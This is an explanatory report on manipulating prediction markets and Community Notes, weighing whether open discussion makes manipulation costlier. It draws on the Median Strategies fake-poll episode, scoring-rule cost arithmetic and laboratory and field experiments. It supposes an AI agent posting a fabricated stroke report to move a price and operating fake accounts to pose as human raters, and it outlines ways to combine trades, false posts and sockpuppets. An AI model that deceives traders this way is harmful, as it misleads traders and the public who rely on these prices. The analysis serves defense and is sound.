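# Open discussion as a defense against AI manipulation of information markets

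## What is an information market, and how can it be manipulated?

An information market is any setting where many people's trades, posts or ratings combine into one signal that others rely on. The best-known kind is a prediction market, which offers contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, the price implies a probability of about 40 percent. Traders can expect to gain by buying if they think the event is more likely than that, or by selling if they think it is less likely. Each trade pushes the price toward what the trader knows or believes, so the price comes to reflect knowledge scattered among many people. Economists call this process information aggregation.

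A published Community Note is also a signal of this kind. Community Notes are short corrections or pieces of context that appear under posts on the social network X. Volunteers write and rate them, and X shows a note to everyone once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This is a "market" only in a loose sense, since no money changes hands, but it still combines many separate judgments into one signal that readers trust. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) similarly groups market prices with trending topics, review scores and follower counts, but notes that prices differ because moving them has a visible cost in dollars.

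Suppose a prediction market on a mayoral race attracts a few dozen trades a day, most of them under ten dollars, and a local news site quotes its price as a 40 percent chance that the challenger will win. The market's page has a comment section. One evening an AI agent, a language model that acts on its own, posts a false report there that the mayor is in hospital after a stroke, with a link to what looks like a newspaper's page. Several traders buy shares in the challenger. The price climbs to 47 cents, and the news site, which updates the figure automatically, now reports a 47 percent chance. By morning somebody has phoned the mayor's office, posted a correction in the same comment section, and sold enough shares to bring the price back down to 40 cents.

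Something similar happened in August 2026, though no one has reported that an AI agent was involved. An unknown firm called Median Strategies published made-up polls, one of which put the Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead, and the Bass campaign shared it on social media. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) describes what followed on the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the price of a Bass win rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favor six minutes after the post, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. The firm admitted a few days later that it had made up the polls.

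These prices now reach many people who don't trade. CNN regularly shows Kalshi's odds on television, the parent company of *The Wall Street Journal* has a partnership to display Polymarket's, and voters and donors treat the odds as a sign of how well a candidate is doing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### Where AI takes part

AI systems can act in these markets as traders, writers, raters and readers. As traders they have improved quickly. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between January and March 2026, and all six lost between 16 and 31 percent. By mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had relayed a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Access is also widening. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood (2026) let customers connect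 their own agents to trading accounts, starting with shares, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that prediction markets would follow.

Polymarket itself publishes AI-written news timelines under many of its largest markets. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes what researchers found in the timelines of 152 markets. One entry contained a false report that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president, and cited an Associated Press story that does not exist. Each entry also gives a reason for a price movement, so a real movement can be attributed to a made-up cause. A small warning labels the feature experimental.

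X lets programs draft Community Notes but reserves rating for human contributors, who decide whether those drafts appear. An AI agent could rate notes only by operating a contributor's account and posing as a person, which makes rating the hardest of the four roles to observe from outside.

AI systems also read the signals. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026), a report by a company that sells monitoring of online disinformation, notes that language models index prediction-market odds and that Google Finance displays them. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes automated portfolio managers that use these prices as inputs and suggests, more speculatively, that many systems reading the same price at the same time may react alike. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) gives this worry some support. It covers a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 user-funded accounts all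 ran on the same model. A false message that persuades one such agent may well persuade many.

### Three routes of manipulation

Manipulation is an attempt to move a market's signal away from what honest information supports. Whether a trade is manipulation depends on its aim, not its size. In the 2024 US presidential race, a French investor bet so heavily on Donald Trump on Polymarket that some observers suspected an influence campaign, but the investor had commissioned private polls and seems to have wanted to make money, according to Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*. An insider who bets on a secret may break a market's rules, but usually pushes the price toward the truth. Trading an asset just before a contract on its price settles, so that the contract pays out, is a separate abuse outside the subject of this report, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026)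 covers it.

The most direct way to manipulate an information market is to trade until the price moves. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, the local headquarters of a German party, the FDP, emailed its members asking them to buy FDP contracts, arguing that many citizens took the published price for a poll result. How much a given sum moves the price depends on who else is trading. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that, in Kalshi's own study of the Los Angeles mayoral primary, more than a million dollars spent on one candidate moved the odds for only nine seconds. Most markets are far less liquid. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87 percent of markets on the 2026 congressional races had a total volume below $10,000. In 69 percent of those small markets with current order books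 (the lists of standing offers to buy and sell), $100 would move the price by five cents or more.

Reporters mostly ignore markets that small, so the imagined mayoral race is less typical than it looks. Ibrahim and Zaki sorted Polymarket's markets by prominence. In the least prominent fifth, about $5,000 of one-sided trading typically accompanied a five-point move, and news articles quoted the odds within a week of a sharp move only 0.55 percent of the time. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.93 percent. They found no group of markets that was both cheap to move and widely quoted. It is less clear whether this protects programs that collect prices automatically, since they may not filter out minor markets as an editor would.

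A manipulator can instead post something false and leave the trading to others. Median Strategies' polls had this effect, whatever their purpose; Kalshi found no bets by their creator on those races. Whenever a contract is open on a chief executive's departure or a bankruptcy, somebody could profit from a rumor about it. Alethea found content farms active around several such contracts, though it claims no causal link between the bets and the content. Falsehoods also reach traders through software. In May 2026 a Polymarket timeline credited the *Financial Times* with news that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, but the link led to a site in a pro-Russian influence network. The site had rewritten the newspaper's cautious report as news of a finished agreement.

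The remaining route is to capture the discussion channel, meaning any place where participants can address one another openly, such as a comment section, a note system, or a feed in which companies report attacks to one another. One manipulator runs several fake accounts that pose as separate people. A lone false post works only if readers believe it, but a group of fake accounts can also make a fringe view look widely held or bury replies that correct false claims. This is the main danger on Community Notes, which has no price to manipulate. Coordinated raters there could try to get a misleading note published or keep an accurate one from appearing.

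A milder version has already occurred around Polymarket. When users dispute how a contract should pay out, holders of a crypto token called UMA debate the question and then vote on it. In an older DL News report, one person said that bettors post their arguments just as voting begins, so that objections arrive too late. This tactic involved no fake accounts, but it shows how people can manipulate a market by controlling the discussion instead of the price.

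These routes are easy to combine. For example, someone can quietly buy a contract, post a false report, have a dozen accounts vouch for it, and sell the contract to people who believe the report.

### What manipulation costs

Manipulation cost is what it takes to move a signal by a given amount for a given time. It consists of capital lost, accounts, labor, time before correction, and risk of exposure.

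Capital lost is smaller than capital spent. Suppose honest information supports a price of 40 cents and a manipulator buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 45. The outlay is $4,500, but the contracts are worth $4,000 on average, so the expected loss is $500. Ibrahim and Zaki attach the same caution to their own dollar figures, which measure the trading that accompanies a move and not what a manipulator would forfeit. The loss can even turn into a gain. If a false comment persuades others to bid the price up to 50 cents and the manipulator manages to sell there, the scheme earns $500. (How many dollars a given move requires depends on the market's pricing rule and on how many others stand ready to trade.)

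The cost of accounts covers opening them and making them look like they belong to real people. Polymarket's US app requires users to verify their identity, while its larger overseas platform lets them trade anonymously with cryptocurrency. Labor includes writing messages, maintaining personas and answering doubters, and it is the cost that language models have most obviously reduced.

Other people largely determine how long a false price lasts before it is corrected. The longer it lasts, the less the manipulator must spend to hold it there. Kalshi's nine seconds is at the short end of the range. At the long end, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shocked the prices of 817 prediction markets and found that the effect persisted even after 60 days (cited in Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). A brief distortion may still be enough if a journalist quotes the price during it, since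 the article stays online after the price recovers.

Manipulators who are caught can be banned, fined or prosecuted. Polymarket has investigated dozens of bets on the 2026 midterm elections and referred at least two cases to its federal regulator, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Kalshi banned and fined several candidates who had bet on themselves. These penalties deter manipulators only to the extent that investigators can connect accounts to their owners, so a manipulator using a disposable account has almost nothing to lose.

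These parts can offset one another. A comment section might reduce the capital a manipulator needs but raise the chance of getting caught, so a change in one part doesn't show whether manipulation has become more costly overall.

### Two hypotheses about open discussion

On one view, open discussion makes manipulation more expensive. Anyone can check a false claim made in public, and a reader who knows better can reply to it and trade against it. Each convincing reply gives other traders a reason to sell, so the manipulator must either spend more to hold the price or give up. Kalshi's spokesman made a related argument about the Los Angeles poll, calling election markets "a filter for misinformation" because traders lose money when they act on bad information. The two-cent move is consistent with that, although the burst of trading on Polymarket suggests that some people did act on the poll.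 Simple questions also helped. *The New York Times* and the polling site FiftyPlusOne both asked Median Strategies for details, received no answer, and left the polls out of their databases. But FiftyPlusOne's head of research conceded that plausible answers might have got through, and a language model can produce plausible answers at almost no cost.

The opposing view is that discussion makes manipulation cheaper, because the manipulator can reach everyone at once. Comments are what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. Instead of having to bet against every informed trader, the manipulator can try to change their minds, or at least make them hesitate. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated markets containing wealthy, biased traders, and found that the distortions were larger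 and lasted longer when other bettors followed the herd and learned slowly. They did not simulate a comment section, but a thread full of apparent agreement could plausibly start a herd.

How well open discussion protects a market depends largely on whether checking a claim takes more work than inventing one, and on whether the correction reaches the same people before they trade. AI can make both inventing and checking easier, since a model that can fabricate a hospital report can also help a skeptic investigate one. The Los Angeles poll spread through social media and news coverage, so closing the comments on Kalshi or Polymarket would not have stopped it. A fair test would compare the same market with and without its own discussion channel, while people keep talking elsewhere, and measure how much a manipulator must spend to produce, say, a five-cent move that lasts an hour.

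## How well do prices resist manipulation on their own?

Even in a market where nobody can talk, other traders can profit by trading against a false price. How well this protects the price depends on how much the manipulator pays each time they move it and how much others earn by moving it back. Both amounts are easiest to calculate when an automated dealer accepts every trade at a price set by a formula called a market scoring rule.

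### What a push costs

The standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current probability with their own and receive the new probability's score minus the old one's. Under the logarithmic version, someone who moves the probability of an event from p to r receives b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it doesn't, where the market's sponsor chooses b. If r is higher than p, the first amount is a gain and the second is a loss.

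Traders usually see shares and prices instead of scores, but the arithmetic is the same. The dealer keeps count of the yes shares (Y) and no shares (N) it has sold, each of which pays $1 if it turns out right, and computes a cost function:

C(Y, N) = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trade costs the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of a yes share is e^(Y/b) divided by e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b). The number b is called the liquidity parameter because the larger it is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount.

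Suppose b is 100 and the dealer has sold nothing yet, so the price is 50 cents and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. To raise the price to 60 cents, a manipulator must buy 100 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5, yes shares. This raises C to 100 × ln 2.5, or 91.6, so the manipulator pays about $22.30, or 55 cents a share. If 50 percent was the right probability, the shares are worth about $20.30 on average, and the expected loss is only about $2.

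The same reasoning works for any push. If p was the right probability, the manipulator gains b × ln(r/p) with probability p and b × ln((1−r)/(1−p)) with probability 1−p. Adding these up and reversing the sign gives:

Expected loss = b × [p × ln(p/r) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−r))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability p and the pushed probability r, a standard measure of how badly r describes an event with probability p. It is zero when p and r are equal. For modest pushes it grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the push about quadruples the loss. With b at 100 and a true probability of 50 percent, the amounts are as follows.

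| Price after the push | Shares bought | Money spent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 20.1 | $10.54 | $0.50 |
| 60 cents | 40.5 | $22.31 | $2.04 |
| 70 cents | 84.7 | $51.08 | $8.72 |
| 90 cents | 219.7 | $160.94 | $51.08 |

These are the losses from a single push. If another trader knows that 50 percent is right and moves the price back from 60 cents, that trader earns $2.04 on average, the same amount the manipulator lost. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated dealers for bets that combine several events, derives the dealer's average loss to traders who correct the price, which is again b times a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The dealer's total payout depends only on the first and last prices, so once the price is back at 50 cents, the dealer is even and the manipulator's money has gone to whoever corrected the price.

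The manipulator has to buy another 40.5 shares to get the price back up to 60 cents, and loses another $2.04 on average. Someone who pushes the price up ten times, with a correction after each, spends $223 and expects to lose about $20, or the whole $223 if the event doesn't happen. If nobody corrects the price, a single push, with an average loss of $2.04, keeps it false until the market closes.

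A sponsor can also make pushes more expensive by choosing a larger b, but must then risk much more money. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the dealer can lose at most b × ln n in a market that starts with no shares sold, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For two outcomes and a b of 100, that is $69. The sponsor therefore risks about $34 for every dollar that a push from 50 to 60 cents costs the manipulator, and would have to risk about $340,000 to make one such push cost $10,000. Repeated corrections raise the manipulator's costs without extra subsidy, so traders who notice false prices quickly are very valuable to the sponsor.

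Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers through order books, so these exact figures don't apply there. Other traders' standing offers take the place of b, and a manipulator who buys through them still pays more than the shares are worth.

### Why a manipulator might make prices better

These corrections also depend on enough traders turning up to make them. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that the prospect of manipulation itself attracts them. They start from Albert Kyle's model of informed trading, in which a trader who knows something about an asset's value trades alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the total of all the orders and sets the price from that. Without the noise traders, the informed trader's order would reveal the information, and the price would adjust before the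 trader could profit.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and whose loss grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by three cents on average, they allow for three cents, so the average target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts like noise, which raises the profit for anyone who knows the real probability, so more people make the effort to find it out. In the model, a less predictable manipulator can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

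In the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson defends the idea that manipulators make prices more accurate on average. He acknowledges that once everyone else's trades are fixed, a manipulator who buys does raise the price. The gain in accuracy is what can be expected beforehand, averaged over everything a manipulator might have wanted and everything the other traders might have known. It comes from the extra research people do because they suspect that manipulators are around.

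The argument also needs several assumptions. Hanson and Oprea (2004) named some of them when they announced an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*: traders are risk-neutral (they care only about their average winnings), can learn more by making an effort, and are uncertain about the manipulator. Traders also need access to the market, enough money to bet against a rich manipulator, and a fair idea of which way manipulators usually push. If everyone expects manipulation in one direction and it comes in the other, correcting for the expected manipulation makes the price less accurate.

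The assumption about effort looks weakest in small markets. Correcting a five-cent push in the example above earns a trader about 50 cents, which is too little for most people to phone a mayor's office and check a rumor. The reward grows with the size of the market, which suggests that the mechanism works best in markets that are already hardest to move.

### Laboratory markets

Experimenters can choose who the manipulators are and compare the price with the correct one, which observers of a real market cannot do. Early results favored Hanson's view. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used an asset that paid one of three amounts. They told half the traders one amount it would not pay and the other half another, so the traders' combined information revealed the correct amount. In some sessions, some of the traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, which gave them a reason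 to push it up. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation had little effect. But everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price, and these markets did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which manipulators tried to influence people who were only watching the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times out of three. Observers, who received no hints, watched the prices and guessed the value. The manipulators earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed a particular value, unrelated to the true one. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that observers made worse forecasts as a result.

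The manipulators in both experiments lost money on bad trades like anyone else. Several of them shared the same goal, so each could hope the others would pay to reach it. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed these obstacles. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of experimental money, and in most rounds a single manipulator had 1,200, a third of all the cash in the market. The manipulator knew the true outcome and earned nothing from trading, only from the mistakes of forecasters, who watched the market and invested according to what they thought would happen.

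Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that the traders' combined hints supported, or 0.59 when the ordinary traders had extra cash. With manipulators, the correlation fell to 0.02. Forecasters new to the experiment would have done better ignoring the market, since their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of the rounds in which they took part. This is consistent with the cost formula, because a trade loses money on average only if it leaves the price further from the truth than before. Prices in this experiment were often far off even without manipulators. Someone who knows that a share will pay 100 can buy it at 57 and make money while keeping the price well below 100. Manipulation may therefore cost nothing for a trader with inside information, but someone who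 invents a false story usually lacks that advantage.

Deck and colleagues also found that manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the offers to buy and sell. The balance between buy and sell offers still gave some indication of the true outcome, and the most successful forecasters used it and ignored the prices. Heavy trading was a sign of manipulation, with about 26 trades per round when a manipulator was active and 16 otherwise. A manipulator who knew observers were watching the offers could presumably have placed misleading ones too. The study ran only one session of each version, and its design deliberately favored the manipulator, so it shows that manipulation can work but not how often it would.

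Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2022), studied how people use prices when they suspect manipulation. They ran 196 markets, each with eight traders and four "managers". Traders bought and sold one asset for each of three possible states, only one of which was true. The traders again had enough information between them to work out which one. The managers then voted on a policy. They gained 400 units if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the others, and received 100 if it kept the status quo. In some markets, two of the eight traders could earn 1,000 units if the managers chose one particular wrong policy.

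Without manipulators, the asset for the true state had the highest price in more than 90 percent of the markets. With them, the figure fell to 75 percent when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and to 68 percent when the other traders knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of manipulators. Manipulators mostly made prices distinguish less clearly between the true state and the false one, and rarely made the false one look more likely.

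When there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, prices were about as informative as usual, and the true state had the highest price in 95 percent of cases. A manager who always voted for the state with the highest price could have expected 374 units. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, so they lost 37 percent of what the market offered by mistrusting it. When they knew that there were no manipulators, they captured 312 of a possible 343. When manipulators were present and the managers knew or suspected it, their votes earned less than the 100 units they would have earned by ignoring the market, although following the prices would still have earned them more than 100.

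Someone who wants decision-makers to disregard a market may therefore not need to move its price. A credible rumor that the market is rigged could do as much harm, at no trading cost.

All four experiments leave out the main step in Hanson and Oprea's argument. The traders received their information from the experimenter and couldn't look for more, and no new traders could join when prices looked wrong. The results show how well a fixed group with fixed information can resist manipulation. In a real market, outsiders might come in and correct the price, or they might not notice that it is wrong.

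### How much money a manipulator needs

Manipulators in the laboratory succeeded with a third of the cash. Smart and colleagues varied the manipulator's share of the money in simulations where a wealthy trader, or "whale", faced 100 well-informed bettors and always valued the contract ten points too high. The error in the price became meaningful only when the whale held about 40 percent of all the money in the market.

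In their mathematical analysis, each trader bets more the further the price is from their own estimate, and the more money they have. The price settles when the bets on both sides balance, which happens when the error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. A whale with 40 percent of the money who is ten points too optimistic shifts the price by four points. A deliberate manipulator can bet as if they were far more optimistic. If the true probability is 50 percent, a manipulator who bets as if the event were certain is 50 points off, and by the same rule would need only 20 percent of the money to move the price ten points. This figure is rough, since the rule is an approximation that works best for small errors.

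Well-informed bettors earned more when there was a whale in the market, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. Mild herding, in which bettors partly adopt the market price as their own belief, barely slowed the recovery, and only strong herding made prices unstable. But the simulated bettors automatically receive a new, fairly accurate hint about the truth in every round. Real traders have to look for this information themselves, so a real market of the same size may be easier to mislead.

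### A field experiment on 817 markets

Older field evidence suggested that the effects of manipulation wear off quickly. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and canceled them before the race, and their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and studied a century of earlier manipulation attempts. They concluded that prices almost always returned close to their previous level. A well-known 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz said that manipulation had little visible effect except during a short transition.

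Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used Manifold, a platform with about 10,000 active users at the time, where anyone can open a market and an automated dealer sets the prices. Its pricing rule differs from the logarithmic one, but it also makes each additional share more expensive. Users trade in a play currency called Mana, which they could buy, or convert into charitable donations, at 100 to the dollar. The forecasts are still good. For example, events priced at around 40 percent have happened about 40 percent of the time.

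Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers selected 817 yes-or-no markets with at least ten traders each and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price had risen by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it had fallen by five, and they left the third alone. They recorded each market's price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because they assigned the markets at random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from their trades or from chance. A single market's history can't show the effect of a trade, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

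The two manipulated groups started ten points apart. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered fastest in the first week, and more than half of the distortion remained after two months. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected a partial recovery because two features of their model stop prices from returning all the way. Traders dislike risk, so each bets only a limited amount against a price that looks wrong. In a simulation with eleven traders, the price recovered only about 40 percent of a five-point push, no matter how much time passed. Traders may also treat the price as evidence and revise their estimates toward it. If they rely on it completely, the price doesn't recover at all.

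The pushes were also cheap, at about $2 or less each, because the researchers left out any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 Mana. Under the scoring rule, which is close to Manifold's in this range, a $2 push in a market near 50 percent loses about ten cents on average. Anyone undoing it could earn only that ten cents, so slow corrections are to be expected.

A follow-up experiment used markets with somewhat higher stakes, where users traded in a second currency that they could exchange for dollars. Manifold ran these markets for a few months, until February 2025. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices of 110 of them by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 and a total of $1,729. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the earlier experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and the gap was still visible on each of the six days with complete data.

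It is hard to know how far this applies to the largest markets. The nine-second recovery in the Los Angeles mayoral primary fits the finding that busier markets recover faster, but it is a single episode reported by Kalshi itself. Rasooly and Rozzi, however, suspect that an expensive push might last longer in very large markets, because others need more money to undo it and may take the large bet as a sign that somebody knows something. They also think their experiment understates the danger, because a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the amounts.

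### Which markets recovered faster

Some markets resisted manipulation better than others. Rasooly and Rozzi recorded several characteristics of each market when they traded, split their sample at the median of each characteristic, and compared how much of the original ten-point gap remained in each half after a week. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect.

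| Characteristic of the market | Gap left where it was high or present | Gap left where it was low or absent | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

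The role of Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, fits the model well. Traders who can look up another estimate don't have to rely on the market price, so they are less likely to believe a false one. But the comparison is imprecise because only about 9 percent of the markets had a counterpart there.

The comparison most relevant to open discussion is between markets with more comments and markets with fewer. After a week, about 31 percent of the gap had closed in markets with more comments, compared with 16 percent in those with fewer. For a single five-point push, that is a difference of about three-quarters of a point. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than researchers usually require, especially since this was one of five comparisons.

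The link between comments and price correction is also only a correlation. Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random which markets to push, but not which markets had comments. A market that attracts many comments usually attracts many traders too, and those traders would correct a false price even if nobody commented. Questions that are easy to research might also encourage both comments and corrections. The researchers used the number of comments as one measure of how busy a market was, and did not study what the comments said. They counted comments written before the push, so the count doesn't show whether anyone objected to the new price. There was also little discussion, with an average of only 3.5 comments per market.

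Testing whether the comments had any effect would require opening and closing comment sections at random, much as Rasooly and Rozzi randomized their trades. They propose a related experiment on "manipulation through buzz", in which the manipulator would try to move the price by posting comments instead of trading.

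## When does letting traders talk make prices more accurate?

The Manifold experiment couldn't show whether comments helped prices recover. In a laboratory, experimenters can let traders talk in some markets but not in others, and compare the prices.

Traders talk all the time. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2020), in *Let's chat... When communication promotes efficiency in experimental asset markets*, quote a Hong Kong banker who lost access to Bloomberg's terminals during an outage in April 2015 and missed the chat service more than the trading tools or the data. But it isn't obvious that talking should make prices more accurate. A trader who knows something that others don't can make money while the price is still wrong, and gives up that profit by announcing it. Also, when a contract has a fixed payoff, one trader's gain is always another's loss, so listeners have good reason to suspect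 that anyone who speaks is trying to move the price.

### What cheap talk can convey

Chat between traders is usually cheap talk, and how much a message can convey depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected two assumptions that economists tended to make: that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes, or that nobody should ever believe it.

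Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to act on it, where the sender would like the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat different. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 cents. An adviser knows the value and wants a listener's estimate to be 10 cents too high, while the listener wants it to be right. If the listener took the adviser's numbers at face value, an adviser who knew that the value was 40 would say 50. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start saying 60, and soon the numbers would mean nothing.

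A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the adviser says only "low" when the value is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The listener's best estimate is 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". An adviser who knows that the value is exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 cents away from both, and so doesn't care which word to use. The adviser prefers to say "low" for any lower value and "high" for any higher one. For example, if the value is 20, saying "high" would lead the listener to guess 65, which is too high even for the adviser. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither side can do better by behaving differently.

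Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get coarser as the two sides' interests diverge. In the example, a bias of 5 cents allows up to three ranges. With a bias of 25 cents or more, no message conveys any information.

A manipulator is a harder case than a biased adviser. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give two examples of situations in which every equilibrium is uninformative: a zero-sum game, and a sender who wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is. Traders who bet against each other are close to the first, and someone who wants a price to rise regardless of the facts is an example of the second. So if people cared only about money, a market's chat room should contain no useful information.

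### Why traders might tell the truth anyway

Theories of communication usually make one of two extreme assumptions. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, some models let people withhold information but not lie, while others, such as Crawford and Sobel's, put no limits on what people can say. People's actual behavior falls between these extremes. In many experiments, a large share of participants tell the truth even when a lie would earn them more, partly because they dislike lying and partly because they dislike being seen as liars.

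Corgnet and colleagues built a market model around these two motives. If traders drew every possible conclusion from prices, the price would already reveal what everyone knew, and chat would add nothing. The model therefore assumes that traders partly fail to work out what others know from the price. Economists call such traders "cursed".

Suppose that all the traders in this market tell the truth and believe one another. A selfish trader can now profit from a lie. Someone who has good reason to think a share is worth only 50 can hint that it is worth more, and perhaps sell it for 140. If everyone reasons this way, honest talk breaks down. It survives only if lying costs the trader more than it brings in, that is, if:

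D + q × (n − 1) × R > gain from the lie

Here D is how much the trader dislikes lying, n is the number of traders, R is the trader's loss from one more person recognizing the lie, and q is the probability that the lie contradicts the true value and so exposes the trader. In the example, lying gains the trader 90, so a trader with a D of 20 would lie if nobody could find out. With eleven other traders, an R of 10 and certain exposure, the same trader would lose 130 by lying and so would tell the truth. Reputation can therefore keep people honest even if they don't mind lying.

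### Twelve traders with a hint each

Corgnet and colleagues tested these ideas with an asset that paid 50, 240 or 490 "francs", each worth a tenth of a cent. Each of the twelve traders in a market started with 1,200 francs and four shares, and learned one amount the asset would not pay. Half learned one of the wrong amounts and half the other, so any two traders with different hints could together work out what the asset would pay. Each session had 17 five-minute trading periods, with a new asset value in each.

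In some sessions, traders could chat for one minute before each period. They could choose from only three messages, "Not 50", "Not 240" and "Not 490", which they could send as often as they liked, to everyone or to selected traders. Traders could also block anyone, hiding that person's past and future messages from their own screen. Blocking was free and reversible. Everyone could see each trader's "reputation" score, the percentage of the eleven others who were not blocking them, so a trader blocked by one person scored 91 percent.

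Average prices were 57 percent away from the true value without chat and 19 percent away with chat, blocking and scores. Traders sent at least one message in 91 percent of the cases where they could, and most of what they said was true.

Other sessions had the same chat but no blocking or scores. The table compares the two versions. A message is misleading if it contradicts the true value, for example "Not 240" when the asset pays 240.

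| | Chat with blocking and scores | Chat without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average price error, compared with no chat | 77 francs | 38 francs |
| Messages that gave the sender's own hint | 80.7% | 60.3% |
| Misleading messages | 12.3% | 21.9% |
| Effect of misleading others on the sender's earnings | No clear effect | Higher earnings |

Chat made prices more accurate even without scores, which suggests that some people tell the truth when lying has no social consequences. Blocking and scores roughly doubled the improvement and eliminated the extra earnings from lying. Without them, a trader who sent only misleading messages earned about 10% more per period than one who sent none.

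These traders don't seem to have misled others by accident. Scores on tests of reasoning and of reading other people's emotions did not predict who sent misleading messages. In the version without reputation scores, people who rated themselves as more sincere in a personality questionnaire sent fewer misleading messages. In the version with reputation scores, people who had been more generous in a separate task did more of the blocking, even though they earned nothing for it.

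Corgnet and colleagues removed the score and the blocking at once, so we can't tell from their comparison which one caused the result. A low score might embarrass a liar, while blocking keeps the lie from reaching some of its audience. The computer randomly assigned new chat names each period, so a bad score lasted only a few minutes and fear of a lasting reputation can't explain the result. That fear might add to the effect on a real forum, where a username may last for years.

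### Making the market more realistic

Corgnet and colleagues also ran versions that were closer to real markets, and chat helped less in most of them. When traders could send the same fixed messages during trading instead of beforehand, they misled one another more often, in 21.6 percent of messages. The average price error was 22 francs larger than with chat before trading, though still smaller than with no chat. The researchers suggest that competing and cooperating at the same time may have weakened traders' motives for honesty.

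When traders could write whatever they wanted during trading, chat reduced the price error by only 29 francs. Traders seldom lied about their hints but also seldom mentioned them. Each trader sent an average of 24 messages per session, and only about five were about the asset's value.

In another version, each hint was wrong one time in five, so a false statement no longer proved that a trader had lied. Most traders still passed on what they had been told, and fewer than 8 percent of messages were deliberate lies that pointed away from the true value. Across all periods taken together, prices improved by only about 15 francs.

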